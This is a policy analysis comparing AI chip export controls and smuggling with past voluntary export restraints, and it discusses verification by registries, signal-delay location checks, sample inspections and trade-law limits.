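The 3 million graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in 2026 seem to confirm this. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, the companies wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally buy. But *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If each card has a fifth of an H200's performance, the delivered cards would match at most 60,000 H200s. Nvidia's planned output would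 then limit the quantity more than any export rule does.

### When coverage widens

Textiles are the clearest example of a restraint that spread. It began with one country's cotton and grew to cover most fibres from dozens of countries. Restraints on steel, televisions and chipmaking tools spread in the same way on a smaller scale.

The other cases fit less well. The United States never asked Japan to count the cars its companies built in Ohio, because those factories employed Americans. President Reagan let the shoe agreements expire instead of extending them to more suppliers. Japan stopped monitoring memory chip prices in third countries after the GATT panel ruled against it, which narrowed the arrangement.

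Governments therefore seem to widen a restraint when leakage hurts the interests that support the restraint and no other interest or legal obstacle prevents it. The record for AI chips is mixed. The United States tightened its limits in 2023 and 2025, then loosened them for China and the UAE in 2026. Its new licence requirements for five countries also exempt buyers with American headquarters. Washington has a reason to restrict American-owned data centres abroad less tightly, because they earn money for American companies, much as Honda's Ohio plant provided American jobs.

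### No friendly customs service

Under the older restraints, the importing government wanted the limits and controlled the last border the goods crossed. If a shirt left Asia under false papers, American customs could still refuse it at the port. American textile producers also had a reason to report suspicious shipments, because they lost sales to these imports.

AI chips going to China cross China's own border last. Epoch AI found unexplained Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia. If those servers contained restricted chips, Chinese officials recorded the shipments but had no duty to stop them.

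The United States therefore has to catch a diverted chip before it reaches its destination. American customs officers see the chip only as it leaves the country, when the declared buyer may look genuine. After that, the United States depends on the transit countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its premises. Textile investigators had the same difficulty with foreign factories, but they could still stop the goods at an American port.

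*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume somebody can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access over a network, but provide no way to do any of this.

Some companies in China lose from smuggling, because each smuggled Nvidia chip may replace one that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker would have sold. These companies are the nearest equivalent to the American textile producers, but they would complain to the Chinese government, which has no obligation to enforce American law.

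### Who earns the scarcity profit

Under a voluntary export restraint, much of the quota rent usually went to exporters who kept within the limit. This gave them a reason to comply, but the rent did not always make up for lost sales. De Melo and Winters (1990) estimate that the American agreement reduced the revenue from an additional unit of labour or capital in South Korea's leather shoe industry by as much as 9 percent. Producers can earn more on each pair they sell and still lose overall if they cannot easily sell the rest elsewhere. In such cases, compliance depends more on government enforcement and the threat of something worse.

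When AI chips are smuggled, the profit from scarcity goes to the people who break the limit. Epoch AI says resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. One broker on its list reportedly sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when the manufacturer's price was about $50 million, a markup of about $26,000 per chip. Another sold 4,800 chips for $230 million when the manufacturer's price was $180 million, a markup of about $10,000 per chip.

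At $10,000 a chip, the estimated 466,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would have brought in $4.7 billion above the manufacturers' prices, before the smugglers' expenses. That total has a weak basis, since it relies on two cases, but the incentive to smuggle was still large in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, was for sale in mainland China for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million).

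Stricter enforcement can increase the incentive to smuggle, because closing some routes raises the price of chips in China and lets the remaining smugglers earn more per chip. A tighter ceiling on car exports also made cheating more tempting, but Japanese carmakers, unlike smugglers, had a lawful quota to lose.

The US Treasury takes a share of the scarcity profit on licensed H200s, and much of the rest goes to Chinese companies with import permits. This profit rewards them for respecting American conditions only if they expect to lose future supplies for violating them.

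### How a yearly leak becomes a stock

A shoemaker or carmaker seeking protection worried mainly about sales in the current year. A limit on AI chips is meant to restrain the total computing power available to a country, so chips that arrived in earlier years still count.

Suppose 100,000 chips leak into a country every year and each works for five years, while the world's stock of chips starts at 5 million and doubles every year.

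| Year (invented figures) | Chips leaked that year | Leaked chips still working | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.3% |

The stock of leaked chips stops growing after five years, when old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. By then it is five times the annual leak. If the government halves the leak in year 6, the stock falls by only a tenth that year, from 500,000 to 450,000.

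In the actual figures, too, the number of smuggled chips may grow while their share of the total falls. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. In a study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. If smugglers moved as much in 2026 as in 2025, the smuggled stock would reach about 1.1 million, but its share would fall to about 2.5 percent.

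A falling share helps if the limit is meant to keep China's AI industry smaller than America's, but the quantity matters more if the aim is to prevent anyone from secretly building a dangerous AI system. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He argues that enough untracked chips could defeat a limit even if most of the world's chips were easy to find, and that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

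*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that chips typically last only a few years, and therefore treats chip sales as less dangerous than sales of chipmaking equipment. But in a restricted market, an old leaked chip remains valuable until buyers can get a better one. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, for example, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

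Remote access to chips abroad gives Chinese users more computing power without adding to the stock of chips in China. ChinaTalk estimates that they could access about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Its range runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it considers this the least certain part of its count. A customer who loses access may still keep any model already trained.

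The delay in sending data between countries seems a weak reason to doubt that distant chips are much use for large training runs, though ChinaTalk raises it. Chips training a model need fast connections to one another, but not to China, and Chinese engineers reportedly got around the delay in 2025 by flying to Malaysia with hard drives.

### Few makers, many resellers

AI chips should be easier to control than shoes, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, according to *An International Agreement*. No outside country can quickly step in as a supplier, as Taiwan and South Korea did with televisions. The car restraint also suggests that having few producers helps, since Japan's trade ministry had only eight main exporters to watch.

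Barnett agrees that concentration makes new production easy to track, and adds that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He considers chips already sold much harder to track. Avellar and Grunewald explain part of the reason. Only a few large distributors handle AI chips, but they usually sell through many small resellers around the world, and following the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible.

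Chips are also very valuable for their size, which makes them easier to hide than cars or steel. The containers of mislabelled Chinese clothing that American customs identified in 2008 held about 48,000 garments each. At an assumed $5 a garment, each container was worth $240,000. At the mainland price of October 2026, a single H200 server was worth almost four of those containers.

Concentration therefore prevents most leakage through rival producers but does much less to prevent resale. How successful the controls look depends on whether smuggling is compared with the world's computing power or with China's. Smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that most Nvidia chips went where they were supposed to. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent,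 not counting smuggled chips, so smuggling was a very large addition to China's computing power.

### China's chipmakers and import permits

The older restraints were meant to help producers in the importing country. A limit on AI chips also helps producers in the importing country, but the government imposing it does not want that result. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm IDC for China's data-centre market in the first half of 2026.

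Huawei is much smaller outside that protected market. Epoch AI expects it to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, though more than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Some of China's domestic supply therefore also comes from leaked components.

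Experts disagree about how long Huawei will remain behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls would last long, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Epoch AI's case is more detailed, working through the memory and manufacturing capacity Huawei would need. But South Korean memory makers were also behind in 1986, and the high prices under the Japanese arrangement helped them catch up.

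China's import permits are the best evidence that a destination country may limit its own purchases. Beijing can evidently keep chips out when it wants to. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 had about as much computing power as all the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

Beijing changes its import policy to suit its own needs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said in July that Beijing was letting in some H200s to ease a temporary shortage of training chips. The import permits also stop lawful imports more reliably than smuggled ones, and the resulting scarcity makes smuggling more profitable.

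## What a negotiated limit on AI chips would need

By late 2026 the United States and China were both limiting sales of Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies, but they had not announced a common ceiling. The most detailed proposal for an international limit on AI computing power is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban the largest training runs and require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to accept monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could check compliance with such a treaty. In November 2026 Nvidia said it trusted Congress to decide which chips countries of concern may buy and "in what quantities" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

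None of these proposals appears to cite voluntary export restraints, and they draw more on arms control than on trade. Applying the lessons of steel, cars and textiles to chips is therefore an inference from the older cases, not a plan that a government or research group has proposed.

### What the ceiling should count

Japan's export ceiling limited the number of cars, so carmakers shipped more expensive ones. A chip ceiling should therefore limit total computing power, as the AI diffusion rule did using total processing performance (TPP). But TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running models.

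Suppose a country may import 316 million TPP a year, the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. It could buy about 133,000 H20s instead. An H100 can move about 3,350 gigabytes a second to and from its memory and an H20 can move 4,000, so the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth. A second ceiling on total bandwidth, set at the level of 20,000 H100s, would limit the country to about 16,700 H20s.

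A yearly ceiling also lets chips accumulate. After five years, this country could own 100,000 H100s. If the aim is to limit its total computing power, the governments could cap installed capacity and let an owner import a new chip only after returning or destroying an old one. Officials would have to know how many chips were already in the country, which is harder than counting arrivals, and also count the computing capacity the country rents abroad.

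### Who is covered and who gets the allotment

Hong Kong's mills replaced Japanese cotton exports because Japan's ceiling did not apply to them. Huawei could do the same by selling chips to a country that had used up its American allotment, though for now it makes too few to matter much. Resellers are the bigger problem, so the limit would have to apply to every resale of a chip, not just the first export.

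Dividing quota by past shipments favoured established firms in Hong Kong and Japan, while the diffusion rule gave every middle-tier country the same allotment regardless of size. An auction would avoid both problems, and the government that ran it would collect the quota rent. If the United States ran the auction, it would face the same legal problems as with its charge on Nvidia's sales to China.

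The importing government could hold the auction instead. Chips smuggled into the country would then reduce the government's income, which would give it a reason to stop the smuggling. In a transit country, however, the government could earn more by allowing illegal resale, because a buyer who plans to resell the chips in China can bid more than an honest one.

### Certificates and a registry

Steel certificates depended on American customs officers to check them at the last border, and Chinese customs officers would not do the same for chips. A chip certificate would therefore have to stay useful after the chip crossed the border, by linking the chip's serial number to an owner and a location.

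Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep a central registry of this kind, ideally including chips that foreign companies re-export. A registry that omitted foreign resales would soon be out of date. Data centres with a special American authorisation, called validated end users, must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require inventories.

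Serial numbers are also easy to copy. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the replica servers carried stickers with serial numbers. A better test, called attestation, uses the secret cryptographic key inside each modern AI chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign a reply. A replica has no key, so it cannot produce a valid signature.

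### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate it, because the signals can be faked and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
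2. The chip signs it and replies.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time.
4. The time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

**Greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. The speed of light in a vacuum, which no network can exceed, gives a more cautious limit of 600 kilometres.

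A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 kilometres away or nearby on a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot prove that someone has moved it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of the idea on a rented chip. The timings ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded gave an impossibly short time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, so the probes' locations need checking too. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method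 is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two nearby data centres.

A smuggler can easily slow a chip's replies, which hides its location but also looks suspicious. Taking over a landmark server or extracting the chip's key would be more effective. With the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising chips by differences in their hardware instead of by a stored key. They tested this on 24 H200s, with 20 runs of about three seconds on each, and achieved up to 100 percent accuracy. But readings from the same chip sometimes varied widely, and it is much easier to tell 24 chips apart than several hundred thousand.

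Cost is not a serious objection. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest figure is about the price of 500 H100s. A more important limitation is that the check starts only when somebody installs a chip and connects it to a network, so it cannot detect a chip that disappears from a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald think governments could have delay checks working in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The longer estimate dates from 2025, before Nvidia had announced its own software. It also concerns a treaty, where the cheater might be a government with far more resources than a smuggler.

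### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as an optional service for managing chips. A small program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, which can check that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. TechInformed, citing Reuters, says the software could estimate which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

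On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the world total.

According to Nvidia's technical description, attestation works on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. So Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H200s licensed for China but cannot cryptographically verify them. Researchers have, however, demonstrated a simple delay check on the H100.

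A smuggler will not install the reporting program, so the useful warning sign is a chip that stops reporting. Someone has to know which chips should be reporting and follow up when one stops. Nvidia could do this, but it also sells the chips, so a foreign government might reasonably want someone else to run the checks. Huang told the Senate in December that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

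The software also cannot show who is renting a chip. To find out, Nvidia reportedly now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating them any chips (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An American reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that properly screened customers there now face a new layer of compliance requirements.

### The Chip Security Act and China's objection

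The Chip Security Act would make verification a legal requirement. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department can choose among options that include periodic audits of the buyer's site and location pings. Rehman argues that audits should be random, since an owner who knows the date can prepare for it, and the Super Micro replicas support that argument.

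The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but his account became more believable later that month, when Nvidia announced it would require its own location software.

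By 9 December 2026 the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to keep chips as capable as Blackwell from China for at least 18 months. Congress was expected to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Paid informants could do part of the job that American textile mills once did by reporting suspicious imports.

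These are American laws, not negotiated limits, and Beijing condemned the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains. It also suspects that American chips contain hidden controls, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

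The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the act does not require them. Some supporters of location checks have also discussed going further. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might one day lock chips remotely, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that restrict their own operation in places subject to export controls.

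A delay check needs no such function, because the chip only has to answer a message. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that Nvidia's built-in software does nothing else. An agreement that included China might therefore have to rely more on physical inspection, which requires no new code in the chip but requires access to Chinese data centres.

### Inspecting a sample

New Matrix's empty office is a reason to choose inspectors who do not profit from the sale. BIS has too few staff to do all the inspections, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. They rate the main options as follows.

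| Check | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of a random sample | High | Expensive, and the owner can stage it |
| Video tour directed by the auditor | Medium | AI-generated video could replace the live picture |
| Order to send chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours | High | Embassies need secure storage and trained staff |
| Signal-delay check | High | Does not work before installation |

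Suppose the country with the ceiling of 316 million TPP uses all of it to buy 20,000 H100s, and the registry lists every chip. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips working. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

**1 − (1 − m)ⁿ**

| Chips missing | 50 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
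|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.1%) | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 200 (1%) | 40% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 (5%) | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 would work almost as well if the country had 200,000 chips, because the chance of detection depends mainly on the share of chips missing. Inspectors would usually catch large-scale diversion but would probably miss a theft of 20 chips.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every fake. If replicas fooled them half the time, the chance of detecting 200 missing chips with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent. One Super Micro defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection, so inspectors also need to check who is showing them round.

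Honest owners also lose chips, because some fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, 90 of the 20,000 chips would fail within a year, and a sample of 300 would have a 74 percent chance of including at least one of them. Unless owners report replacements and keep the dead chips, most inspections would raise a false alarm.

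The sample also cannot reveal chips that never entered the registry. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 similarly concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Sampling can show whether lawfully imported chips are leaving a country, but finding chips smuggled in requires other evidence, such as trade records and informants.

### What a breach costs and how the deal ends

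Foreign steelmakers exceeded their ceilings in 1971 and apparently faced no penalty. American customs later deducted mislabelled clothing from China's quotas, and a chip agreement could do the same with missing chips. But a one-for-one deduction would recover only the chips that inspectors found to be missing. If they found a quarter of the diverted chips, as Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, the agreement would have to deduct four chips for each one found just to cancel the gain.

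As with textile quotas, the penalty would give the importing country's government a reason to police its own buyers. It would not deter a government already refusing chips, as Beijing was in 2026.

A chip agreement also needs an expiry date and a schedule for revising the ceiling as chips improve, because past limits have ended badly or lasted too long. Japan capped its car exports for nine years after President Reagan stopped asking for a limit, and the United States abandoned its diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply. The duty to account for delivered chips should last longer than the ceiling. Otherwise an owner could lawfully stop reporting on the day the agreement expired, when many of the chips would still have years of use left.

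### Whether trade law allows it

The 1994 ban on voluntary export restraints probably does not cover a limit that a government adopts for security reasons, because it exempts measures taken under other parts of the GATT. The ban might cover a deal in which Beijing asked the United States to send fewer chips to protect Huawei, since that deal would shelter a domestic industry, as the ceiling on car exports did.

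A security-based ceiling would still break the GATT's rule against export restrictions unless an exception applied. Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. Two of them could fit AI chips: trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a war or "other emergency in international relations".

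The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A World Trade Organization panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel may judge whether an emergency exists and whether the measure could plausibly protect the security interest at stake. In December 2022, in a case about origin labels, another panel found that American tensions with China over Hong Kong did not amount to such an emergency. Its reasoning could extend to chips. The ruling has no legal force, however, because the United States appealed it to a body that had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019. China filed its own complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022.

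The clause on military supplies is a stronger defence for refusing chips to an arms maker than for rationing them to an internet company. Commercial terms would weaken either defence. If a country can raise its ceiling by investing in American data centres, as the Commerce Department considered allowing in early 2026, it is hard to argue that the ceiling protects essential security. Leaving such terms out would make the limit easier to defend, but it would give the two sides less to bargain with.
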